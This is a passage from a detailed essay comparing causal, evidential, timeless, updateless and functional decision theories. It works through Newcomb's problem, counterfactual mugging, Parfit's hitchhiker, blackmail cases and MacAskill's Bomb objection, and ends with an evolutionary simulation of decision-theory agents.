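That difference is real, but it disappears once Andy has worked out both payoffs. He can then tell what his computation will output, so he knows that the other column is impossible, but he no longer needs it. An agent that could predict its own choice before it had finished comparing its options would have more trouble, as designers of programs that choose by proving theorems about themselves have found.

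Yudkowsky also admits that nobody can test the predictions on which the three theories differ. A TDT agent takes one box, finds a million dollars, and says that she would have got only $1,000 by taking both. A CDT agent takes both, finds $1,000, and says that she would have got nothing by taking one. Each made only one choice, so neither can check her claim about the choice she didn't make. Watching more games would not help, because all three theories predict that people who take one box usually find it full.

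An experimenter could not settle this dispute about decisions by waiting until the predictor has filled the box and then pushing Andy's hand towards both boxes. Andy would leave with $1,001,000, as a causal theorist would expect. A TDT agent would expect this too, because the push changes where Andy's hand goes but not what his computation outputs.

Yudkowsky concludes that we can choose how to construct these "what if" statements, and he wants to construct them in whatever way leads agents to do well. A causal theorist need not accept this. If no observation can refute TDT's answer to "what would have happened?", none can confirm it, and she may think the ordinary meaning of the question favours her own answer.

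### A bet against an agent who does not foresee her choice

A CDT agent may also make a prediction that *can* be tested, namely what will happen when she does the thing she actually does. Yudkowsky's third button, which takes both boxes and stakes $100 at five for one on box B being full, exploits this. The bet is worth taking if the chance of a full box is above 20%. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a TDT agent and a CDT agent who still relies on the 63% rate from past games value the buttons as follows:

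| | CDT agent who puts the chance of a full box at 63% | TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $630,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $631,000 | $11,000 |
| Both boxes and the bet | $631,215 | $10,905 |

The CDT agent presses the third button, but the box is full only 1% of the time for people like her, so she loses $95 on average. Here she is mistaken about the world, and anyone who kept a record of such bets could show her the mistake.

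She can correct the mistake without giving up CDT. If she notices that she is about to take both boxes, she should lower her estimate to 1%, decline the bet, and take both boxes anyway. So the bet is an objection to causal agents who fail to foresee their own choices, not to two-boxing. But it does expose a gap in the plain causal formula. An agent who follows the formula calculates as though her act carried no information about the box, and nothing in the formula requires her to put that information back before she bets. A TDT agent needs no separate correction, because the probability of a full box in her calculation changes with the option she is considering.

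### Where the theory came from, and what the 2010 paper leaves out

Several people had come close to TDT before Yudkowsky described it in public. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* traces related ideas to a mailing-list discussion in 2002. The most developed forerunner was Drescher's book *Good and Real*, published in May 2006. Penguin Random House describes it as an attempt to reconcile a mechanical universe with consciousness, choice and ethics. Drescher analyses Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in the book and suggests that the second may reduce to the first.

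Drescher's 2009 talk illustrates his approach with an example. If the universe is deterministic, its complete state a billion years ago either was one that, by the laws of physics, leads to his right hand being up now, or it was not. If he would like it to have been such a state, he need only raise his hand. He does not cause or change anything in the past, but he argues that he has as much choice about which kind of state it was as he has about his hand. TDT can say more exactly what varies here. The ancient state stays fixed, and the agent imagines a difference only in what follows from it, which depends partly on the output of his own computation. Drescher called the theory in his book "modified evidentialist" and said that Yudkowsky and others might be arriving at a more rigorous one.

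Yudkowsky had been slow to publish because he thought a proper explanation would take a small book. On 13 August 2009 Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong, explaining that TDT seemed unlikely to be published soon. Within a week Yudkowsky posted his summary, including the formula. He estimated that the theory could solve 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature, provided someone set up the diagram correctly.

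Drescher responded on 20 August by proposing "metacircular decision theory". His agent would also choose which facts to hold fixed when she imagined her options. She would pick whichever set of facts led to the best results, and repeat the process until her choice stopped changing. Yudkowsky answered that she would first need some decision theory to judge which results were best. If she started with CDT at 7 a.m., she would end up taking one box only if the predictor had examined her after that time. Drescher accepted that his proposal was too simple, and said that TDT looked more promising to him than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own.

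The long paper, which followed in 2010, explains the motivation and the diagrams in detail but doesn't give the formal algorithm. Yudkowsky says he is putting this off because he wants to add some significant steps related to *ratifiability*, an idea that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it once she was sure she was going to do it. For a CDT agent who meets Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. The paper doesn't include the extra steps, so it doesn't settle how a TDT agent should use predictions of her own choice while she is still making it.

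In 2013, Alex Altair, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a shorter account, *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*. MIRI described Altair's formulation of TDT as more precise than Yudkowsky's, but still recommended Yudkowsky's 2010 paper to anyone who wanted to develop the theory, because it is more comprehensive.

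## Choosing policies instead of acts: updateless and functional decision theory

Before he published TDT, Yudkowsky already knew of a case it could not handle. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, described it in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she was someone who would have paid the $100 after tails. She hears of the game only now, so she could not have committed to paying in advance. She will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel quantum worlds, to rule out the thought that a version of her in another world is collecting the prize.

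Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying simply costs her $100. Nesov asked his readers whether giving up the money for a purely "counterfactual benefit" could be "an example of winning".

CDT, EDT and TDT agents all keep their money. If a TDT agent sets the output of her computation to "pay", she changes what Omega would have done after heads. But the coin does not depend on her computation, and she knows how it landed, so she holds it fixed and finds that paying only loses her $100. Yudkowsky thought she should pay, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. In July 2009 he admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but he could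 not formalize how a choice made in one state of knowledge should follow from another.

One of Nesov's readers suggested a more familiar case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would pay Bob back. Other readers pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that Bob would presumably have given you the prize even if you weren't the sort of person who would repay him.

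Another reader imagined a second being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet this being with probability p and Omega otherwise. A plan to pay Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better plan only if p is below about 33%. An agent who follows the plan that looked best in advance therefore has to know what value of p she should have used then, and meeting Omega does not settle that.

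### Wei Dai's proposal

Dai offered a general method in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because an agent who follows it never updates the probabilities of possible worlds when she observes something.

In Dai's proposal, the agent is a program, S, that takes an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. Dai asks what would follow if S returned a different output on X. Any larger program that runs S, or a logically equivalent subroutine, on X would receive that output and continue accordingly. A world can be treated as one of these larger programs, with the agent inside it.

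The agent may not know which world program she is in, so she starts with a list of them, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Her utility function ranks the ways in which all of these programs might run. If E is one complete set of histories for the programs on the list, she chooses the output Y that maximises

EU(Y) = Σ P(E if S returns Y on input X) · U(E)

Dai left the probabilities in this formula to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates what each output would imply. He had no account of how the subroutine should work or of how to translate a person's wishes about the physical world into preferences about programs.

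To apply the formula to Omega's offer, suppose that the agent begins with $100. (Dai's own version has Omega ask for the money after heads.)

| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns "pay" when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Returns "refuse" when asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays the $100. She has received the input "tails, and Omega wants $100", but she still gives the heads column its full weight, because what happens there depends on how she responds to that input.

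An agent who never updates can still act on what she observes, as Dai shows with an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Balls are drawn one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored for accuracy. Her answer after seeing one red ball makes a difference only in the runs of the world program where the first ball was red. In those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red, so her best answer is 4/9, the same answer she would give after updating. The two methods differ only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens to her in worlds where she observes something else.

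Dai has since become less confident in UDT, and in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he says he is unsure whether it is even on the right track. One puzzle he lists is that "indexical" values, such as wanting things to go well for oneself in particular, are not reflectively consistent. In Omega's offer, for example, a selfish agent cares before the toss about how she would fare after either result. After tails, she may care only about the person she has turned out to be, who gains nothing by paying. UDT avoids this conflict because its utility function ranks whole histories without regard to which one the agent is in, but a selfish agent can fairly ask why she should adopt such a utility function.

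### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai soon found a mistake in his first version. Suppose Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees only its own number and chooses A or B, without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 considers what would follow if her program returned A on the input "1". It might then also return A on the input "2". By symmetry, returning B on "1" would then mean returning B on "2", so both options are worth nothing. Alternatively, returning A on one input might mean returning B on the other, in which case both options are worth $10. Either way, she has no reason to prefer one option, so she may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

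The revised theory, UDT1.1, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to February 2010, has the agent set her input aside at first. She compares complete policies, each of which assigns an act to every possible input, and only then looks up what the best one assigns to the input she received. If π is a policy and x is her input, she chooses the π that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(o if S follows π) · U(o)

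and performs π(x). The numbered copies have four policies to compare: A for both, B for both, A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. The last two are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way and end up with different letters.

Some readers objected that the first version could also succeed if the agent's mathematical intuition happened to lead copy 1 to believe that A would earn the money and copy 2 to believe that B would. This is true, but somebody would have to supply those beliefs, which would already contain the solution. Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault. TDT's definition of a computation supports his suspicion because it includes the inputs. Copies that see different numbers therefore run different computations, and fixing the output of one does not fix the output of the other.

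Soares and Fallenstein separate UDT into two ideas that do not depend on each other. One is to choose a policy before taking observations into account. The other is to imagine a different output of the agent's algorithm instead of a different physical act. An agent can adopt either idea without the other:

| | Imagines a different physical act | Imagines a different output of the computation |
|---|---|---|
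| Takes observations into account, then chooses an act | CDT | TDT |
| Chooses a policy, then looks up the act | "Updateless" CDT | UDT1.1 |

They credit the first idea to several earlier writers, including the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among overall policies. Wolfgang Spohn reached the second idea independently of Yudkowsky.

One argument for choosing policies is that an agent who does so can always imitate one who updates, because "do whatever updating recommends" is itself a policy, while the reverse is not always possible. The best policy is therefore at least as good as updating, judged before any observation. The LessWrong introduction *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a remedy for wanting different things at different times, as when someone sets an alarm and then keeps pressing snooze. Neither argument will persuade a person who has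 just learned that the coin landed tails and doesn't see why she should still be bound by how things looked before.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which far more people agree that the agent should pay. She is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. For her, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

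Once she is in the city, a CDT agent sees that paying cannot cause anything good. An EDT agent also sees no reason to pay. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that she can already see she is in the city, so paying would bring her no further good news. Both agents know in the desert that they will reason like this later, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver very probably leaves them behind.

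Judged in advance, the two plans are worth

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

A driver who judged faces correctly only slightly more than half the time would be enough to make paying the better plan.

Yudkowsky counted this among the problems that TDT solves, because the driver's behaviour depends directly on what the agent will do. But the agent chooses in the city, when she already knows that the driver has rescued her. If she treats her arrival as settled, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her nothing, so she refuses, like the others.

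A TDT agent recalculates all the consequences of her output, even those she has already seen. Her arrival in town depends on the driver's judgement, which depends on her output, so when she imagines refusing to pay, she imagines that she is still in the desert. The same rule explains why she turns Omega down. The coin flip, unlike her rescue, does not depend on her output, so she keeps its observed result fixed.

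A driver who can make mistakes creates a further difficulty. A TDT agent might still use her arrival as evidence about facts that her computation does not affect, such as whether the driver misread her. If she is almost sure she will refuse to pay, her arrival suggests that the driver made a mistake. Holding that mistake fixed, she concludes that the driver would have left her in the desert if her promise had been honest, so she refuses. If she is fairly confident that she will pay, her arrival suggests that the driver read her correctly, and she pays. With a 99% accurate driver, she refuses only if she initially gave herself less than about a 1% chance of paying. TDT therefore solves the problem for most agents who have updated on reaching the city, but its answer can depend on what they expect of themselves, a matter that Yudkowsky's 2010 paper leaves open.

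Daniel Hintze compared EDT, CDT, TDT and UDT1.1 in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). According to *Timeline of decision theory*, he used Parfit's hitchhiker and the curious benefactor, which appears to be a version of counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares cite him for the result that CDT and EDT agents die in the desert. The two problems are useful together because the agent's observation depends on her own computation in the first and on a coin in the second. TDT treats these cases differently, but UDT1.1 pays in both because it compares plans before the agent has observed anything.

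### The equation for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares combined TDT's causal diagrams with an updateless treatment of evidence in functional decision theory (FDT). If x is what the agent has observed, the formulas for CDT and FDT are:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a), x) · U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) · U(o)

FDT(x) is a variable in the agent's own diagram. It stands for the output of her decision function when she has observed x. (Her probabilities and the diagram itself are inputs to the function too, and in the paper they also appear in the variable's name.)

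The FDT formula differs from the CDT formula in two ways. First, an FDT agent, like a TDT agent, intervenes on the output of her computation instead of on her physical act. Second, when she observes x, she keeps her original probabilities and changes which variable she intervenes on, whereas a CDT agent discards every possibility in which x is false. After seeing rain, for instance, an FDT agent asks what her function should return for "rain". The answer has no effect in worlds where it is dry, so those worlds add the same amount to each option's expected utility, and she takes an umbrella, as a CDT agent would.

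The second difference separates FDT from TDT. When Omega asks an FDT agent for $100, she does not reduce the probability of heads to zero. She considers what her decision function should return for the input "Omega wants $100", finds that "pay" has an expected value of $4,950, and pays.

An agent using the equation chooses a single act, so the numbered copies have the same problem as under Dai's first version. FDT("1") and FDT("2") are separate variables, and the agent cannot infer what happens to one from setting the other. In footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a form of FDT that chooses a whole policy, though as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Both forms still need the diagram, which nobody has a general method for drawing.

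### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In a variant of Newcomb's problem from Drescher's *Good and Real*, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind *on seeing that both boxes are full*. CDT and EDT agents who saw two full boxes would take both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find box B empty.

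An FDT agent asks what her function should return for "both boxes are full". Let q be the chance that she would take both boxes on finding box B empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, her options are worth:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) Taking one box is better whatever q is, so she does that and leaves $1,000 that she can see. She reasons that if she took both, the box would probably have been empty. At one point Yudkowsky and Soares write the formula with the observation "full" as a condition. That must be a slip, since the condition would raise the value of taking both boxes to $1,001,000 and reverse the answer. Their calculation correctly leaves it out.

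If she would always take both boxes on finding B empty, so that q is 1, the plan to take one box is worth $979,010 more than the plan to take both. The plan to pay the driver is better than the plan to refuse by the same amount. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome of the hitchhiker's problem turns it into the problem with transparent boxes, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the two equivalent.

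Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because people picture the money in one story and the desert in the other, or because it feels wrong to cheat someone who has saved your life. They do not trust intuitions that change with how the problem is described. They add that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to taking one box if they had advance notice. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B, and they find it alarming that a theory of rational choice could lead someone to pay to avoid information.

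The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees the agent $1,000 more. He accepts that people who choose this way usually leave with only $1,000. The equivalence with the hitchhiker also supports his view, since anyone who is sure that a visible $1,000 is worth taking can conclude that the hitchhiker's reason for paying is moral rather than self-interested. Critics of FDT have strengthened the objection with a case called Bomb, in which the agent can see that following the best policy will kill her.

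### Mechanical blackmail

A blackmailer holds information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, and she does not want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

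CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she can safely blackmail them. An FDT agent asks what her decision function should return for the input "I have received the letter". If it returns "pay", she gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program. The FDT agent therefore refuses, and if the predictor is perfect, she never receives a letter.

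Suppose instead that the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes someone who would refuse for a payer with probability e. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so it is the better policy only if e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example e is 0.09%. Refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses even with the letter in her hand, although she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and she would pay. (The paper prints "0.011%", which would cost only $110 and would favour refusing.)

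The agent in this example does worse than a CDT agent would with the same letter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because the agent's policy nearly always keeps the letter from arriving. The policy has value only because the blackmailer responds to it. If she sent the letter to everybody regardless of her predictions, an FDT agent would pay.

Choosing policies does not by itself defeat every blackmailer of this kind. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail", a researcher threatens a trading program with a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher uses a copy of the program's original source code to predict whether it will pay. Once the researcher has this copy, the program gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. An updateless version of CDT compares policies by their physical effects, and nothing the program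 does now can affect the researcher's copy, so it leaves itself open to blackmail. It may even give up as much as $49 million to avoid being rewritten. A UDT program reasons that the original code, given the same choice, would decide as it does. It therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher, who can predict this too, never deploys the virus.

### The five theories compared

In the table below, an asterisk marks an answer that is disputed or that depends on how one reads the theory. CDT's marked answers reflect Neal's argument about conscious simulations and Joyce's procedure for reaching a stable state of mind, and EDT's reflect Eells's tickle defence. TDT's marked answers require the agent to let her own observations vary when they depend on her choice. UDT and FDT agents pay Omega only if they thought it unlikely enough that they would meet a being that rewards refusal.

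| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes* | One box* | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate* | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Chewing gum | Chew | Abstain* | Chew | Chew | Chew |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable* | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay* | Pay | Pay |
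| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box* | One box | One box |
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse* | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay* | Pay* |
| Numbered copies | No settled answer | No settled answer | No settled answer* | Choose differently (UDT1.1 only) | Choose differently (policy form only) |

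## Does doing better make a choice rational?

Defenders of TDT and its successors hold that the better decision theory is the one whose followers end up with more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. The philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) quotes this passage in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and rejects the argument.

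Yudkowsky and Soares measure results by the average utility an agent would get if she faced a problem many times. They imagine someone who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking version of the gum problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smoking has no effect on cancer, so her chance of avoiding it has the same value, L, whether or not she smokes. An FDT agent averages $990,000 + $1,000 + L over the two problems. An EDT agent who refuses to smoke averages $1,000 less, and a CDT agent, who smokes but takes both boxes, averages $979,000 less.

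Causal theorists can accept these averages. Their dominance argument rests on what Schwarz calls the "Could-Have-Done-Better" principle: an agent should not choose an act if she knows it would leave her worse off than some alternative she can identify. This principle compares one person's options given the boxes in front of her, whereas the argument from results compares people who choose differently and therefore usually find different amounts in box B.

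### Fair problems

No theory gets the best results in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in almost every problem, but a predictor could reward exactly the people who follow it. A mind reader could also give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would then get nothing.

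Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box. They have not been able to construct a fair problem in which an FDT agent does worse than an agent following a rival theory.

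Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent in their paper, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The rule of this game refers only to acts, so the game seems to meet their rough definition of fairness. Yet Fiona always loses, because her copy does whatever she does, while CDT and EDT agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare Fiona's score in this game with a CDT agent's score in a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of that CDT agent. This is sensible, but they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. Until someone finds one, a defender of FDT can dismiss an awkward case as unfair without showing that it is.

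Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 review based on his report for a philosophy journal, objects that the word "depends" is not neutral between decision theories. If an outcome depends on whatever the agent's behaviour is evidence for, EDT agents will often do best. If it depends only on what she can affect, a causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which she cannot affect. Schwarz thinks FDT does best only on a special reading "tailored to FDT".

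Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, suggested a way around the problem in his reply to MacAskill. He represents a decision problem as a tree that branches at each chance event and each choice, and the agent must respond in the same way wherever she has the same information. Nothing in the tree can refer to her method of deciding, so unfair problems cannot arise. The best policy is the one with the highest average payoff over the whole tree, and UDT selects it by definition. This makes the standard precise for a single agent who has no uncertainty about logic. But critics of UDT object to measuring payoffs from the start of the tree, before the agent has observed anything.

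### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

Schwarz gives a simple case in which he thinks an FDT agent acts absurdly. The agent has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. She is sure she will never face a similar threat again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who has already received a threat, so he finds this reason irrelevant to her.

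A reader objected that an FDT agent would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes, as she would in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz answered that his example needs only a blackmailer who is accurate enough. He is right about that, but he doesn't claim the case proves much, since neither side can defend its verdict from premises the other accepts.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Once the threat has arrived, a CDT agent loses $1 and an FDT agent loses everything. A CDT agent facing two full transparent boxes gets $1,001,000, while an FDT agent gets $1,000,000. FDT agents have the higher average only because they seldom receive threats and often find full boxes. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should take this into account. But to test rationality, he prefers to compare theories over a wide range of problems, "no matter how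 these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, but he concedes that he cannot prove it is the right one.

The engineer could also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the twin dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a prisoner cares about her twin's years in prison as much as her own. If the twin stays silent, her own silence reduces their total from ten years to two, and if the twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. A CDT agent who cares this way therefore stays silent. Similarly, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will not pay a blackmailer.

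Schwarz would build agents like these for a world such as ours, where Newcomb's problem almost never arises. One reader complained that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them. The complaint doesn't affect Schwarz's argument, which is only that a successful agent does not have to follow FDT. It would matter if he were proposing a new rule of choice.

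### A father who faced the same choice

In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, an agent wonders whether to have children. She knows children would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose that not existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life 6 and a happy life 10. She thinks it 50% likely that her father's decision came from the same computation as hers, and if it didn't, she assumes she exists whatever she chooses. An FDT agent values having children at 6 and remaining childless at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in her position takes her existence for granted, stays childless and is happy.

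One reader replied that the comparison is unfair because the agents have different options. The CDT agent can remain childless and live happily, but an FDT agent who remained childless would never have existed. This reply assumes FDT's account of what would have happened, which a causal theorist rejects. Another reader argued that the father's choice cannot have been the same as the agent's, since the argument for having children gives *him* no reason to have any. Schwarz answered that the agent only needs some reason to believe the choices were the same.

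The case also exposes a gap in the argument from results, which doesn't specify whom to include when averaging those results. Among people who exist, FDT agents in this situation have worse lives than CDT agents. But if people who were never born also count, with a score of 0, FDT fathers do better by their children than CDT fathers, who would not have had any.

### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill bases his main objection to FDT on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he offers a case, called Bomb, in which FDT violates it.

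The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the predictor expected the agent to take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she left it empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

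CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns. Let V be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death. Before the prediction, the average costs of the two policies are:

Take the left box: V ÷ 10²⁴

Take the right box: about $100

Taking the left box is the better policy unless V is more than $10²⁶. If she valued her life at $1,000,000, taking the left box would cost her a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar on average.

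Demski accepts this result. He compares the critic to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. He thinks a decision problem should always describe how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents on that whole process. MacAskill's description gives the predictor's error rate, which implies that nearly everyone who would take the left box finds it empty.

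The comparison with gambling is inexact, because a gambler who has lost can't take back her bet, while the agent facing the bomb has not yet chosen a box and can still save her life for $100. Demski therefore also needs the claim that the agent's choice now and the simulation's choice long ago are one decision. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, argues that one-boxing must be correct once we assume that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill can grant this dependence and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to choose the box with the bomb.

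MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the agent's original probabilities. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks her original probabilities would favour the avocado. Demski convincingly replies that the original probabilities apply to policies, and that even before she tasted anything, the best policy was to pick whichever sandwich she turned out to like.

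Another participant in the discussion noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left box, she will take it, so an agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Even under UDT, that agent should pay the $100, because the simulation never had to respond to a bomb. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a 2026 post, restates the case so that the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

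With this correction, an agent who sees a bomb may herself be the simulation. If she cares only about what happens to her, she can reason that the choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated and that the left box will kill her if she is real, so she takes the right box. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness because it ranks whole histories. The participant who raised the point thought this could be a problem for a theory meant for human beings. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before opening her eyes. The first participant agreed, but did not know what to say to a person who had made no such commitment and now saw the bomb.

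### Judging acts, dispositions and theories

MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled what they are evaluating. He compares the question to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows other rules, such as not bringing her queen out too early. In the same way, a standard for right acts may differ from the best method of making decisions. In Bomb, the answer changes with the thing we judge:

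| What we judge | When we judge it | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | After she sees the bomb | The right box, which costs $100 instead of her life |
| Her disposition | Before the predictor simulates her | The left box, which almost certainly saves her $100 |
| Her whole decision theory | Over her lifetime | Depends on the problems she will meet |

A CDT agent can agree with all three rows, since a disposition she acquires early enough has a causal effect on the prediction. MacAskill therefore recommends "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules by their expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is better to be a cooperative person, for instance because other people can tell what she is like. He sees no contradiction, because one verdict is about an act and the other is about a character.

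He also doubts that the argument about the daughter favours FDT. In a society that burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would want her to follow any other theory. Nobody could do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment, so the best procedure for people is a collection of rough rules.

Demski replies that these distinctions clarify the conflict but don't remove it. On the global view, an agent may be right to acquire a disposition and wrong to act on it, but Demski wants a theory on which the best procedure produces the best acts. He also appeals to reflective consistency, since CDT and EDT agents would often choose to follow FDT in later problems. This appeal gives the argument from results some force against causal theorists because it relies on their own standard. However, that standard gives a CDT agent no reason to take the left box once the bomb is in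 it.

### Decision theories in simulated evolution

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the matter by simulating a population of 10,000 agents who met in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. A third always defected, as CDT agents would, a third always cooperated, and the rest followed FDT. If both players cooperated, they got 7 points each, and if both defected, they got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time. Topper assumed that any two FDT agents who received the same signal would make the same choice.

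The FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified the other player as an FDT agent, and otherwise defected. In the first generation they averaged 6.8 points, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. In each generation, Topper copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and changed the type of a random 0.1%. High scorers were more likely to be copied, and low scorers were more likely to be removed. FDT agents came to dominate the population. When he made the signal less accurate, they gained this advantage only if its accuracy was about 65% or higher. At 60% or below, they always defected and spread no faster than the defectors.

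These runs show that agents who recognise and cooperate with their own kind can take over a population of defectors, even when the signals are fairly unreliable. The runs are weaker evidence for FDT as a theory of rational choice. The signal reveals how a player decides, not what she will do, so the unconditional cooperators do badly even though they always cooperate. The game is therefore not clearly fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

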